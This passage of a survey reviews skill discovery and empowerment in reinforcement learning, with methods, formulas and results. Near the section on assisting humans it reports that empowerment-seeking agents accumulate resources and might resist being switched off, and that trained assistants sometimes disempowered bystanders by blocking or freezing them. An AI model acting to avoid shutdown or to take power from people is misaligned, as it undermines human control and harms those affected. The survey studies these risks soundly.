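CLIP's scores were too noisy to serve as the whole reward, and an agent trained only on them learned to hold still. Setting α also involved a trade-off. A four-legged robot trained with α = 0 flipped less than 20% of the time but hardly left its starting point, while one trained with α = 0.1 never flipped and travelled much further. When Yang and colleagues asked for a cheetah that stayed upright and avoided one side of the track, it only stayed upright. In a simulated kitchen, descriptions such as "robotic arm is stretched" changed where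 the arm moved, but the team found no way to use the resulting skills for kitchen tasks.

Multiplying METRA's reward by f also weakens a safeguard: going back normally cancels the reward for going out. With α = 0, a robot could in principle keep accumulating reward by repeatedly walking forward upright and rolling back upside down without penalty.

### Spreading a few labels

*COLLIE* (Luan, Mu and colleagues, 2026) gets its scores from labels of good, neutral or bad on short clips of the agent's behaviour, rather than from a foundation model. Most of its experiments used only 40 clips of 20 states each, far too few to cover everything an agent might do, so COLLIE spreads each label to nearby states.

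"Nearby" refers to distance in METRA's φ, where states a few steps apart lie close together and so probably deserve the same label. For a state s, let d₀, d₁ and d₂ be the distances to the nearest bad, neutral and good examples. COLLIE multiplies METRA's reward by

w(s) = (e^(−d₁) + 2e^(−d₂)) / (e^(−d₀) + e^(−d₁) + e^(−d₂)).

A state at distances 1, 2 and 3 from bad, neutral and good examples, respectively, has a weight of 0.42, while a state at distances 3, 2 and 1 has a weight of 1.58. Calculating these weights requires no extra training. To get more use from each label, COLLIE selects clips for labeling that look least like those it already has.

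Luan and colleagues measured safe coverage as the number of safe squares of ground the skills visited minus the number of unsafe ones. They compared COLLIE with METRA, with a method that trains a classifier on similar labels, and with a version of COLLIE that used hand-written weights instead of labels.

| Task | METRA | Trained classifier | COLLIE | Hand-written weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, go north | −1,426 | 1,307 | 1,333 | 1,381 |
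| Ant, stay within a range | −1,247 | −428 | 362 | 621 |
| Ant, avoid holes | 1,179 | 1,132 | 1,149 | 1,296 |
| Humanoid from images, avoid holes | 22 | 76 | 81 | 75 |

The labels helped most when a large part of the ground was off limits. But for the ant that had to avoid holes, COLLIE did slightly worse than METRA, and even the hand-written weights improved on METRA by only 10%. COLLIE's assumption is also weakest at the edge of a hole, where safe and unsafe states may be a single step apart.

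With ten labels instead of 40, the ant's score for going north fell to 801 and varied widely between runs. Replacing φ with straight-line distance between states cut the score to 658, so the score depends heavily on the learned distance. The two humanoid and four-legged tasks with images needed 100 labels each.

### Naming behaviours instead of grading them

In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026) ask a labeller to assign each clip of the agent's behaviour to a category, such as "running" or "kicking the ball", or mark it as irrelevant. If labellers only graded clips as good or bad, the agent couldn't learn from the grades that people want both running and jumping. Other methods ask people which of two clips they prefer, but an agent trained that way may end up with many versions of one popular behaviour.

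A network learns to predict these categories, and part of each skill's code says which category it should belong to. The agent's reward has three parts: one for exploring, one for making skills distinguishable, and

log p(assigned category | state, action).

This last part is −0.22 if the network gives the assigned category a probability of 0.8, and −2.30 if it gives 0.1. Dividing the skills equally among the categories stops them from all ending up in the easiest one. The weight on this part starts at zero and grows as labels come in, so the agent has some varied behaviour to show people before they start labelling it.

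Hussonnois and colleagues prove that when there are many categories, asking people to name them uses their time better than asking for preferences. The chance that a comparison gives any information about a wanted category is inversely proportional to the number of categories, while the chance that a name does so doesn't depend on that number. On later movement tasks, agents pretrained with their method were more likely than not to beat each alternative, including one that learned from preferences.

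Their cheetah learned to run forward and do backflips because both were on the list of wanted behaviours. Yang and colleagues counted the same kind of movement as a failure, and no measure of diversity or distance could show which of them was right.

In both this study and COLLIE, a program supplied the labels by applying the researchers' rules. The results therefore show how few labels the methods need, but not how well they work when human labelers get tired or disagree. Luan and colleagues did test random labeling errors near the boundary of the unsafe area. The largest errors reduced the ant's score for going north from 1,333 to 1,084 and made almost no difference when the ant had to stay within a range.

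### Changing one thing and leaving the rest alone

An agent can also avoid some unwanted behaviour without anyone judging it. Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen (2025), in *Focused Skill Discovery*, start from a state that is already divided into variables, such as the positions of the agent and of each object. Each skill has one or more target variables, and its reward is

r = (sum of skill rewards for the target variables) − (penalty for changes to the others).

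The skill reward can come from Variational Intrinsic Control, DIAYN or LSD, applied to one variable at a time. A skill for picking up a hammer then gets a lower reward if the robot knocks over a glass on the way.

Focused skills are also easier to combine. Suppose a panel has ten switches. Twenty skills that each turn one switch on or off can produce all 1,024 settings when run in sequence. If each skill instead set the whole panel at once, the agent would need 1,024 skills to reach every setting. In experiments by Colaço Carr and colleagues, sequences of focused skills reached three times as many final states as sequences with the same number of original skills.

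DUSDi, an earlier method by Hu and colleagues, penalises the mutual information between a skill and the variables it isn't supposed to affect. This penalty can miss damage that every skill causes. If every skill breaks the glass, an observer can't use the broken glass to work out which skill the agent used, so the mutual information is zero. The focused reward penalises the change itself, and skills learned with it did better than DUSDi's on two tasks where side effects mattered.

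The method doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones, and someone has to supply the variables. *Independently Controllable Factors* used a similar reward to learn the variables from pixels, but only in toy problems.

### Is this the designer's reward again?

If a person or a language model decides which states are worth reaching, the agent may again be relying on a reward from outside. The extent of this reliance depends on the method.

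| Method | What comes from outside | What the agent contributes |
|---|---|---|
| CODE-SHARP | A language model's knowledge, usually the source code, a list of skill categories | A test of which rewards it can learn from, and the behaviour |
| RATs | Language and vision models, 13 basic functions | Success rates, and a record of which code worked |
| FoG | A description of wanted and unwanted states | A learned measure of distance, and the behaviour |
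| COLLIE | 40 to 100 labelled clips | The same, and the spread of each label |
| Named behaviours | A list of categories and labelled clips | Varied behaviour within each category |
| Focused skills | The variables that make up the state | The values it can reach for each variable, and the behaviour |

The objection is strongest against CODE-SHARP, because the language model writes the reward functions instead of the agent learning them. The agent's experience only determines which ones to keep. Bornemann and colleagues removed the game's list of goals from the source code, but their instructions for writing programs still use the success test for a wooden pickaxe as an example.

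In tests with a smaller language model, removing the source code lowered CODE-SHARP's average success rate in Craftax-Classic from 73% to 62%, and the system never produced working skills for iron tools or diamonds. The language model had used recipes from Minecraft, a similar game with different rules. The agent's failure to make progress can show that a recipe is wrong, but not what the right one is. In the kitchen, by contrast, CODE-SHARP did well with only a description of the starting state, presumably because the language model had already learned how kitchens work.

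FoG and COLLIE leave more to the agent, which still learns φ from its own experience. The outside signal only makes some of its movements earn more reward than others. Earlier methods needed similar help, such as the cropped life counter in Montezuma's Revenge. One sentence about flipping applies to every skill the cheetah learns, whereas an ordinary reward function would describe only one.

A foundation model isn't always the best source of guidance. Yang and colleagues also multiplied METRA's reward by handwritten scores. These did worse than FoG at training a cheetah to run without flipping, where good running is hard to define in a formula. They beat FoG when the agent only had to stay out of a marked area, a rule that is easy to write correctly.

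## Rewarding states from which the agent can reach many others

An agent may know how to kick a ball in ten directions, but it can't use any of those skills from the other side of the field. Skill rewards don't lead it to the ball, because they depend only on what happens after a skill starts. Potential empowerment measures the value of the starting state. It is the most information that the agent's choice of behaviour could give about its future state. An agent rewarded with this quantity at every step will look for places where it has many options, without a person or a language model telling it which outcomes are desirable. But potential empowerment is hard to compute, because it requires solving a separate maximisation problem for each state, over everything the agent could do there.

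### Estimating empowerment with neural networks

The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm solves this problem in small worlds, but it has to list every action sequence and every state. An agent with five actions has 3,125 possible sequences of five steps and about 10²¹ sequences of thirty steps. A black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible states.

Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, replaced these lists with neural networks. In their method, VIM, a decoder q looks at the first and last states, s and s′, and guesses the action sequence that connected them. This gives a lower bound of the same kind as a skill classifier's:

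Eₙ(s) ≥ H(A | s) + E[ log q(a | s, s′) ].

VIM trains the decoder on past experience, then shifts the distribution of action sequences towards those the decoder can recover. Another network learns to predict the resulting empowerment from s alone, so the agent can later estimate a state's empowerment without trying any sequences.

VIM's estimates of empowerment from images were close to the exact values in rooms with up to 400 states, with a horizon of five steps. In a world with a locked door, empowerment was highest around the key and, once the agent held the key, near the door. In a maze filling with lava, an agent that always took the action with the highest expected empowerment built a wall to hold the lava back. In a physics simulation, the agent learned to escape a predator.

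Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, did without the decoder. Their method, LatentGCE, assumes that the final state is a matrix times the action sequence, plus Gaussian noise. The empowerment of such a channel has an exact formula,

Eₙ(s) = max ½ Σᵢ log₂(1 + gᵢpᵢ),

where gᵢ measures how strongly the actions can push the final state in direction i, and pᵢ is the effort the agent spends on that direction, out of a fixed total. Suppose the total is 1. If the agent can push in one direction with g = 3, it has 1 bit of empowerment. If it can push equally well in two independent directions, it splits its effort and has 1.32 bits. Real movements aren't linear, so LatentGCE trains networks to compress observations and action sequences into codes for which the formula roughly holds.

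A pendulum offers the most options when it is upright, because gravity then helps the agent reach other positions. Of the three methods Zhao and colleagues compared, only LatentGCE consistently balanced the pendulum upright. It also balanced the pendulum from images, and it kept a one-legged hopper standing.

Neither method scaled far beyond such problems. Both rate fixed action sequences, so they underestimate what an agent can do when it reacts to what happens. VIM's training is also unstable because errors in the decoder distort the choice of action sequences, which degrades the data the agent collects next. LatentGCE needs examples of many different action sequences in the states where empowerment is high, and these examples get harder to collect as the agent's body gets more complex.

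### Using skills to measure a place

In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues estimate a state's potential empowerment from the skills that work there. Their algorithm, Skills Estimate Empowerment (SEE), trains two policies. The skill policy carries out the skill that the code z selects. The other, called the positioning policy here, takes the agent to states where its skills work well.

1. The positioning policy acts for the first 100 steps. Call the state where it stops s₀.
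2. The agent draws a random skill z, and the skill policy runs it for the rest of the episode. This is 300 steps for simulated bodies and up to 900 in Craftax-Classic.
3. A classifier learns to recognise the skill from a starting state and a later state.
4. The skill policy trains on the classifier's reward.
5. For each state the agent visits, SEE predicts the value of eight random skills started there. Their average is the positioning policy's reward.

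The switch in step 2 makes the agent practise its skills in the states that the positioning policy tends to reach. This in turn improves the positioning policy's estimates of how valuable those states are.

The classifier scores a skill z, a vector of length 1, with

f(s₀, s₊, z) = z · (φ(s₊) − φ(s₀)) / 0.1,

where s₊ is a state a random number of steps later. As in METRA and CSF, a skill does well by moving φ in the direction z. The skill policy's reward for reaching s′ is

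r = f(s₀, s′, z) − λ log E[ exp f(s₀, s′, z̃) ],

where the average runs over random skills z̃. With λ = 1, this approximates the usual skill reward, so the average value of the skills is a lower bound on potential empowerment.

The second term in r discourages long journeys. Suppose z has two dimensions. A skill that moves φ by 0.3 in exactly the right direction has f = 3, and the second term subtracts 1.59, leaving a reward of 1.41 nats. Moving φ by 1.0 raises f to 10 but the reward only to 2.06. With λ = 0, the reward would rise from 3 to 10. SEE therefore keeps λ at 0 for the first 30% of training, so that the agent learns skills that travel, then raises it to 1 over the next 50%, so that the values become estimates of empowerment.

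Ji and colleagues adapt a result from Variational Intrinsic Control to show that each round of training can only raise the skills' effective empowerment if the classifier is perfect and the updates are exact. Neural networks don't meet these conditions in practice.

### Results on simulated bodies

The first tests used a simulated ant in a walled arena with a ball. When empowerment covered all 42 numbers in the state, the positioning policy moved the ant to the centre of the arena and kept it there, and the skills moved it outward in different directions. This fits the theoretical work of Ji and colleagues in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, which shows that empowered agents in small, discrete worlds go to central states from which they can adapt. When empowerment covered only the ball's position, the ant walked to the ball, and its skills kicked the ball in different directions.

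In BuilderBench, a robot gripper operates in a bounded area with three cubes that start in a corner. The positioning policy moved the gripper behind the cubes and kept it there, and the skills knocked the cubes in different directions.

VIM and LatentGCE did much worse. When empowerment covered the full state, their ants barely moved. When LatentGCE's ant did get to the ball, it kicked the ball into a corner, where the ant should have the least control over it. With the gripper, both methods disturbed the cubes but didn't stay close to them.

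The comparison may be somewhat unfair to VIM. Neither older method had complete public code, so Ji and colleagues wrote their own versions. Their version of VIM failed to identify the centre of a box as the best place for a ball, although VIM did so in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues.

### Tools, houses and staying alive

Craftax-Classic has 22 achievements, such as collecting wood, making a pickaxe and defeating a zombie. SEE's agent unlocked seven or eight per episode without any reward from the game. According to Ji and colleagues, an agent using the best earlier intrinsic reward unlocked about 5.5 after the same amount of training.

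That earlier reward comes from *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, by Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026). It is higher for states whose futures are hard to predict, provided those futures consist of states the agent has already visited. The agent would therefore get a high reward for reaching a trapdoor that drops it into a random familiar room, even though it can't control where it lands.

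It is unclear whether the two agents had equal practice. *Scaling Empowered Agents* reports one billion training steps for SEE in its text but two billion in its list of settings, and the schedule for λ matches the second figure. Training the classifier took nearly as many additional simulated steps.

In one episode, the positioning policy collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword. From there, different skills led the agent to make a pickaxe, mine stone, build a furnace, plant a sapling, sleep or defeat an enemy. Ji and colleagues describe this as first accruing power and then spending it. Materials and tools increase the number of things the agent can do next, though they don't unlock anything by themselves.

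Early in training, the agent also learned to defend itself at night by surrounding itself with plants and crafting tables, an arrangement the researchers call a house. It also learned to dodge and kill zombies and skeletons. An agent that maximises its empowerment has a reason to stay alive, because it can't control anything once it dies.

Survival alone doesn't explain the rest of the behaviour. When Ji and colleagues gave an agent a reward of 1 for every step it stayed alive, it learned to survive but not to do the more complex crafting. The evidence for building is less systematic because it comes from selected episodes in five training runs, which show that building occurs but not how often.

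### What each part of SEE contributes

Ji and colleagues tested two ways to train the classifier. The conditional version follows the definition of empowerment closely. It copies the simulator's state at the switch and runs fresh skills from there, so every training example starts where its skill started. The joint version can use any two states from the same episode, so the classifier gets more varied examples but no longer measures quite the same quantity. SEE uses the joint version for simulated bodies and the conditional one in Craftax-Classic.

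The table shows what happened when they changed one part of the algorithm at a time.

| Change | Simulated bodies | Craftax-Classic |
|---|---|---|
| No switch between policies within an episode | Positioning policy often ends far from the centre, ball or cubes | Positioning policy unlocks few achievements |
| The other type of classifier | Ant barely moves when the full state counts; little difference with the cubes | Many achievements, but the empowerment estimate collapses |
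| A general network in place of φ(s₊) − φ(s₀) | Ball visits 280 squares instead of 539 | Less stable training and worse behaviour |
| λ = 1 throughout | Little difference | Far fewer achievements |
| λ = 0 throughout | Little difference | More than nine achievements, but no valid estimate of empowerment |

The version without a switch still learned meaningful skills from the usual starting point, but it failed because the positioning policy requires information about what the skills can do from other starting points.

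The agent in the last row unlocked the most achievements, but its reward no longer estimated a lower bound on empowerment. Part of SEE's success in the game must therefore come from the incentive to move far in φ, which SEE shares with METRA and CSF, rather than from empowerment. Measuring empowerment requires the normalised reward, but the agent unlocks fewer achievements with it.

### Choosing what counts

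The ant's two destinations show how much its behaviour depends on which variables count towards empowerment. The researchers wrote no reward for approaching the ball, but they chose to count only the ball's position. In Craftax-Classic, the classifier's only input was 12 numbers describing the agent's inventory. This avoids rewarding skills that harm the agent, but many of the game's achievements involve collecting or making things, so a reward based on the inventory already favours them.

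Counting every difference between states causes other problems, because small movements can then give an agent more empowerment than travel. The ant's arena has 576 one-metre squares, so an agent that could reach any of them would have 9.2 bits of empowerment. An agent that could hold one leg at any of 1,000 distinguishable angles would have about 10 bits without taking a step. If arbitrarily small differences count, empowerment has no upper limit.

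SEE limits this by adding random noise to the classifier's input states, which hides differences smaller than the noise. But someone has to choose the amount of noise, and the noise doesn't always prevent the problem. With the conditional classifier and the full state, the ant's estimated empowerment was high because the classifier had learned to recognise small movements. Replacing φ(s₊) − φ(s₀) with a general network also produced higher estimates for the ant but worse behaviour.

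A rising estimate is therefore weak evidence that the agent has gained any useful control. Ji and colleagues recognised this and also directly measured results such as the ant's distance from the ball and the number of achievements. These measures support their claim that SEE works in larger worlds, but only after people have specified which changes are worth controlling.

### Rewarding someone else's reach

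An agent that maximises its own empowerment gathers resources, rebuilds its surroundings and avoids death. In a game this looks clever. Near people, it could take materials they need, and the drive that makes it avoid zombies could also make it stop anyone from switching it off. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, warn that intrinsic rewards of this kind may lead to antisocial behaviour. They instead reward an assistant for the influence of a person's actions:

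E_H = E[ Σₜ γᵗ I(aₜᴴ ; s₊ | sₜ) ],

where aₜᴴ is the person's action and s₊ is a later state. This is a form of effective empowerment, because it depends on how the person behaves.

The assistant learns two predictions of the future, one that uses the person's current action and one that doesn't. Its reward is the difference between the two predictions' scores for the state that follows. Suppose the person chooses between two doors with equal probability. If the doors lead to different rooms, knowing the choice doubles the predicted probability of the right room, and the reward is log 2 = 0.69 nats. If an obstacle keeps the person in the same room whichever door they choose, the reward is zero. The assistant can therefore earn reward by clearing the obstacle without knowing which room the person wants.

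Myers and colleagues first tested this in a grid where the assistant could move blocks out of a simulated person's way. They compared it with AvE, an earlier method that measures how widely a person's random movements would spread. With two blocks, both methods did about equally well, although AvE learned faster. With more blocks, the new method did much better than AvE, which did worse than an assistant that acted at random.

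They then used Overcooked, a cooking game in which two players share a kitchen. The assistant observed images and worked with a simulated partner trained to imitate human play. The table gives the average game score.

| Kitchen | New method | Infers the partner's reward | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
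| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method scored highest in every kitchen, beating the random assistant by 21% to 40%. In the ring-shaped kitchen, the assistant waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a different pot was nearly full. Following the partner gave the partner's choice more effect, even if it wasn't the quickest way to finish a dish.

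Myers and colleagues also prove that, over a long enough horizon,

√E_H ≤ (β/e) J,

where J is the person's average reward and β measures how consistently they choose better actions. Greater empowerment therefore guarantees a higher minimum for J. But J is an average over goals spread evenly across everything the person might want, so the result says little about any one goal. Having a child, for example, leaves a family with fewer choices of holiday, and an assistant shouldn't discourage them for that reason. The method also assumes that the assistant can see the person's actions, and the researchers haven't tested it with real people.

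### Harm to bystanders

Helping one person can reduce the options of another. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this in five-by-five grids with a simulated user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. The user and the bystander each walked to goals that reappeared elsewhere once reached.

One assistant maximised the user's empowerment, and the other inferred the user's goal and helped with it. For each, the researchers added up the bystander's effective empowerment over an episode, looking three steps ahead at each point. They counted a layout as a case of disempowerment if the total was lower than with an assistant that acted at random. The table gives the share of 100 random layouts in which each assistant disempowered the bystander.

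| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The assistant harmed the bystander in different ways. In one layout, it moved boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't move them back because it could only push, and stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left it there because the user's goal never appeared in that corner.

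Both assistants faced the same layouts, so the differences between the columns come from their objectives. These differences were statistically significant only in the last two rows. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze it to stop them. The empowerment-maximising assistant assumed that the bystander moved at random and planned around it. A random assistant with the power to freeze presumably uses it sometimes, so the last row may compare the trained assistants with a lower baseline.

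A more capable assistant was sometimes less harmful. The empowerment-maximising assistant disempowered the bystander less often when it could move any box from anywhere than when it had to stand next to the box. Yang and colleagues think the more capable assistant had more ways to help the user, so it was less likely to get in the bystander's way.

Another experiment rewarded the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the user-only version had disempowered the bystander, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user earned significantly less reward. The sum weights both people equally, which is only one possible choice, and the experiments can't show whose control should matter more.

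Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a formula that favours people with less power. They argue that mutual information is a poor measure of a person's power because it doesn't show which goals the person can achieve and ignores the limits of human planning. For each possible goal g, they instead calculate C(g), the discounted probability that the person will reach it, given how people behave. A person's power in bits is then

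I = log₂ Σ_g C(g)².

Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to goals the person can reach reliably. Two goals that the person can reach with certainty give 1 bit, while four goals that the person can each reach with probability one half give 0 bits.

To combine the power of several people, they use

P = −log₂ Σ_h 2^(−ξ I_h),

where I_h is the power of person h and a larger ξ gives more weight to the weakest. With ξ = 1, two people with 3 bits each have a combined score of 2. If one has 5 bits and the other 1, the score falls to 0.91, although the total is still 6 bits. Raising the stronger person from 5 bits to 10 would increase the score only to 1.00, so an assistant would gain much more by helping the weaker one.

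This formula would penalize an assistant for a bystander's loss, but the assistant needs a model of how people would pursue each goal they might have. Heitzig and Potham analyse the consequences in simple hypothetical situations and leave experiments to a companion paper.

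## What theory says about preparing for tasks set later

In *Empowerment – an Introduction*, Salge and colleagues argue that being prepared has value even before anyone knows what the preparation is for. For example, most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even if they have no bottle to open. Their AI Empowerment Hypothesis is that an agent that seeks empowerment, without being given a task, will behave in ways that help with many tasks. They support this with examples such as balancing a pole, but note that the agent won't go to a state with low empowerment, even if someone wants it there. They leave open the question of when empowerment helps with a task that arrives later.

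Several later papers prove results relevant to this question. They all assume that the later task has a new reward but the same environment.

### Skills at the corners

In the three-cell corridor with γ = 0.9 and the agent starting in the middle, the achievable occupancies form a triangle whose corners are the policies of staying, going left and going right. Apart from a constant factor, a policy's return is the sum of each cell's reward times the policy's occupancy there. This sum is linear, so we can find the best policy by sliding a straight line across the triangle in the direction of increasing return. The line last touches the triangle at a corner, or along a whole edge if there is a tie. So every reward has an optimal policy at some corner, and every corner is optimal for some reward. An agent with one skill per corner could handle any later reward by picking the right skill.

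In *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach and colleagues ask whether skills that maximise mutual information fill these corners. The mutual information between skill and state equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from each skill's occupancy to the average occupancy of all the skills. In the corridor, the mix of skills that maximises this information goes left 32% of the time, goes right 32% and stays 35%. The average occupancy is then (0.29, 0.42, 0.29), and each skill's occupancy diverges from it by 1.26 bits, which is the middle cell's potential empowerment.

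The skills always sit at corners. If one didn't, its occupancy would be a weighted average of some corners. Replacing it with skills at those corners, in the same proportions, would keep the overall average the same but move the skills further from it, so the mutual information would rise. The skills in use are also all equally far from the average. If one were further than the rest, running it more often would raise the mutual information. A corner closer than this common distance gets no skill.

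For example, suppose a lobby has three unreliable doors to three rooms, and the agent stays in whichever room it enters. If we ignore the time in the lobby, each door corresponds to one corner of a triangle.

| Door | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Distance from the average of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.45 bits |
| B | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0.45 bits |
| C | 35% | 35% | 30% | 0.22 bits |

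The mutual information is highest, at 0.45 bits, when the agent uses doors A and B equally often and never uses C. If a later task rewards being in room 3, the agent would earn the reward 30% of the time by using door C, but only 10% of the time with either of its two skills.

In larger worlds, the skills can miss far more corners of the polytope. With |S| states, the average occupancy has |S| − 1 free values, and the common distance adds one more unknown. Each skill in use imposes one equation on these |S| unknowns, so barring coincidences there are at most |S| distinct skills, and giving the agent more codes would only produce duplicates. The polytope can have as many as |A|^|S| corners, where |A| is the number of actions. With ten states and four actions, there are at most ten distinct skills but up to about a million corners.

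Eysenbach and colleagues checked two other objectives, which also miss corners. In one example, adding actions to the mutual information still covered only three of six corners. In another, they learned a policy for each state–action pair, with a reward for that pair alone, much like learning a separate reward for each outcome. None of these policies was optimal for a task that gave equal reward in two of the three states, because each policy heads for a single target, while the best policy for the task stays in whichever of the two states it starts in.

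### Starting from the average

The skills' average occupancy turns out to be more useful for an unknown task than the incomplete set of corners would suggest. Suppose the agent starts from an occupancy ρ, learns the reward r, and moves to a new occupancy ρ*. Eysenbach and colleagues define the cost of adapting as

cost(ρ, r) = min over ρ* of [ regret(ρ*, r) + D(ρ* ‖ ρ) ],

where the regret is how far the return falls short of the best possible, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They prove that

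min over ρ, max over r, of cost(ρ, r) = max I(Z ; S),

and that the best start, ρ, is the average occupancy of the skills that maximise mutual information.

The agent can always move all the way to the best policy, which has no regret, so its regret plus the distance it moves need never exceed the distance from ρ to the furthest achievable occupancy, ρ⁺. An adversary can force the total up to this limit by choosing the reward log(ρ⁺(s)/ρ(s)), which makes the total at least D(ρ⁺ ‖ ρ) whichever policy the agent moves to. The best start is therefore the one whose furthest occupancy is as close as possible, and a classic theorem in information theory shows that this smallest distance equals the maximum mutual information.

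In the corridor, the furthest policy is 1.26 bits from the skills' average. If an agent instead starts by spreading its time evenly over the three cells, it is 1.58 bits from the policy of staying in the middle. If it starts by always staying in the middle, it is infinitely far from the other two corners, because it never visits the end cells.

However, the definition of adaptation makes it much easier than it is in practice. It lets the agent change its occupancy directly, whereas a real agent changes the weights of a network and has to find out by trial how each change affects which states it visits. The theorem's guarantee is also for the worst possible reward, which may be nothing like the tasks people set. The theorem supports running randomly chosen skills as a starting behaviour, but not picking the best skill without training further.

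### Skills as practice tasks

An agent can also discard its skills and keep the rewards that defined them. *Unsupervised Meta-Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2018) uses these rewards as practice tasks for meta-learning, which trains an agent on many tasks so that it learns a new one quickly. Normally a person has to write the practice tasks.

The theoretical argument starts with a hidden goal. Suppose one square of the nine-square room is the goal, each move always has the same result, and the agent learns only at the end of an episode whether it is standing on the goal. If its exploration ends in square s with probability ρ(s), it needs 1/ρ(s) episodes on average to find a goal there, and can then return every time. If the agent knows the probability p(s) of each goal, it should make ρ(s) proportional to √p(s) to minimize the average number of episodes.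 With two possible goals that have probabilities of 90% and 10%, it should search them 75% and 25% of the time, which takes 1.6 episodes on average, compared with 2 if it searched them 90% and 10% of the time.

If the agent doesn't know p, the worst case is that the goal lies in the square it searches least. Searching all nine squares equally often minimises the average search time in this case, at nine episodes. The mutual information between skills and final states is highest when each skill ends in its own square and all squares are equally likely. Drawing a skill at random and using its reward as a practice task therefore spreads the goals evenly, which is the right preparation for the worst case.

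The argument requires that the agent can reliably reach every state. The comparison also covers only learners that search at random. A learner that remembers where it has looked would find the goal in five episodes on average. Gupta and colleagues extend the argument to tasks that reward only following one exact path, which covers the optimal behaviour for any reward. But the resulting guarantee is loose, because ordinary rewards also provide information along the way.

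In practice, they ran DIAYN, discarded its policy and kept its skill classifier, so that each skill code z defined a task with the reward log q(z | s). They then used the MAML algorithm to search for initial network weights from which a few training steps would produce a good policy for any of these tasks. They tested this method on a point that had to reach given positions, a half-cheetah that had to run at given speeds and an ant that had to walk to given places.

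In all three cases, the agent learned new tasks faster than one that started from scratch. It also beat an agent pretrained to seek novelty and one that started from the best DIAYN skill. On the first two bodies, it eventually matched an agent that had practised on hand-designed tasks, but on the ant, the agent with hand-designed practice did better. When the hand-designed tasks didn't suit the test, practising on them often worked less well than practising on DIAYN's tasks.

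The theory of missing corners would predict the poor result from fine-tuning a single skill, although MAML starts from good network weights rather than from an average occupancy. Gupta and colleagues also found that practice still helped on the point and the ant when they replaced the trained classifier with a random network, which suggests that the precise choice of tasks matters less than the theory implies.

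### Empowered states are central

The theorems about skills assume a fixed starting state. Potential empowerment also compares starting states, and the AI Empowerment Hypothesis is mainly about which of these an agent should seek. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues prove that

E_pot(s₀) = min over q, max over p, of D(p ‖ q),

where p is any occupancy the agent can achieve from s₀ and q is any distribution over states. Potential empowerment is thus the radius of the smallest ball that contains everything the agent could do from s₀, with distance measured by D. The proof uses the same classic theorem as before.

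An empowered state is central in that the agent can reach very different futures from it, though it need not be in the middle of the map. Ji and colleagues tested this in a five-by-five grid where some squares were locked and the key lay at the top of a hallway. They estimated each state's potential empowerment from a sample of the polytope's corners and trained an agent to seek high values. The agent fetched the key first, then walked to the centre. In an eight-by-eight grid divided by a wall with a gap, the gap had the highest values when the agent looked far ahead, but the centres of the two halves also scored highly when it looked only a couple of steps ahead.

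They also express empowerment as time saved. Suppose each of four skills leads reliably to a different corner of a room. An agent that picks a skill at random on each attempt needs four attempts on average to reach a given corner, while an agent that uses the right skill needs one. The logarithm of the ratio of four to one is 2 bits, which is the mutual information between skill and corner. In general, the average number of attempts is one divided by the probability of success, so the average log-ratio of attempts is the mutual information.

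### A guaranteed minimum

To connect empowerment to tasks, Ji and colleagues suppose that the agent learns its skills from s₀, then receives a random reward and picks the best skill for it. The reward in each state is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/b(s). Here b is a reference distribution, and with an even one the variance equals the number of states. This scaling keeps the results the same if someone splits a state into two identical halves. Let J be the average reward that the best skill earns. An agent with only one skill has J = 0, since it can't adapt. For a finite set of states, the theorem is

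J(s₀) ≥ I(Z ; S₊ | S₀ = s₀) / (c√(2π)), with c ≈ 0.8.

The guaranteed minimum is about half of the effective empowerment in nats.

The proof starts from the fact that the best skill does at least as well as the better of two alternatives, a particular skill z and a random skill. Both alternatives earn zero on average, so the better one earns on average half the gap between them. The average gap grows with the distance between z's occupancy and the average occupancy. The proof then shows that the mutual information can be large only if these distances are large too.

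This partly confirms the hypothesis. In a small world with no information about future tasks, empowerment guarantees some ability to adapt, but the guarantee weakens as the number of skills grows. If two doors lead reliably to two rooms, J is 0.80 and the guaranteed minimum is 0.34. With 16 doors and 16 rooms, J is 7.1 and the minimum is only 1.4.

### A more empowered state can be less useful

A guaranteed minimum for each state doesn't tell the agent which of two states is better. Suppose it has to choose between two lobbies and can't come back. Lobby X has two doors, which always lead to rooms 1 and 2 respectively. Lobby Y has three doors, intended for rooms 3, 4 and 5. Each of Y's doors leads to its intended room 80% of the time and to each of the other two rooms 10% of the time. The reward in each room is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the time in the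 lobby doesn't count.

| | Lobby X | Lobby Y |
|---|---|---|
| Potential empowerment | 1 bit | 0.66 bits |
| Average reward with the best door | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| The same, if only rooms 3 to 5 ever pay | 0 | 0.59 |

An agent that seeks empowerment goes to X, although Y gives slightly more reward on average. The unreliable doors at Y greatly reduce information but reduce reward less, and the third room adds another chance of a high reward.

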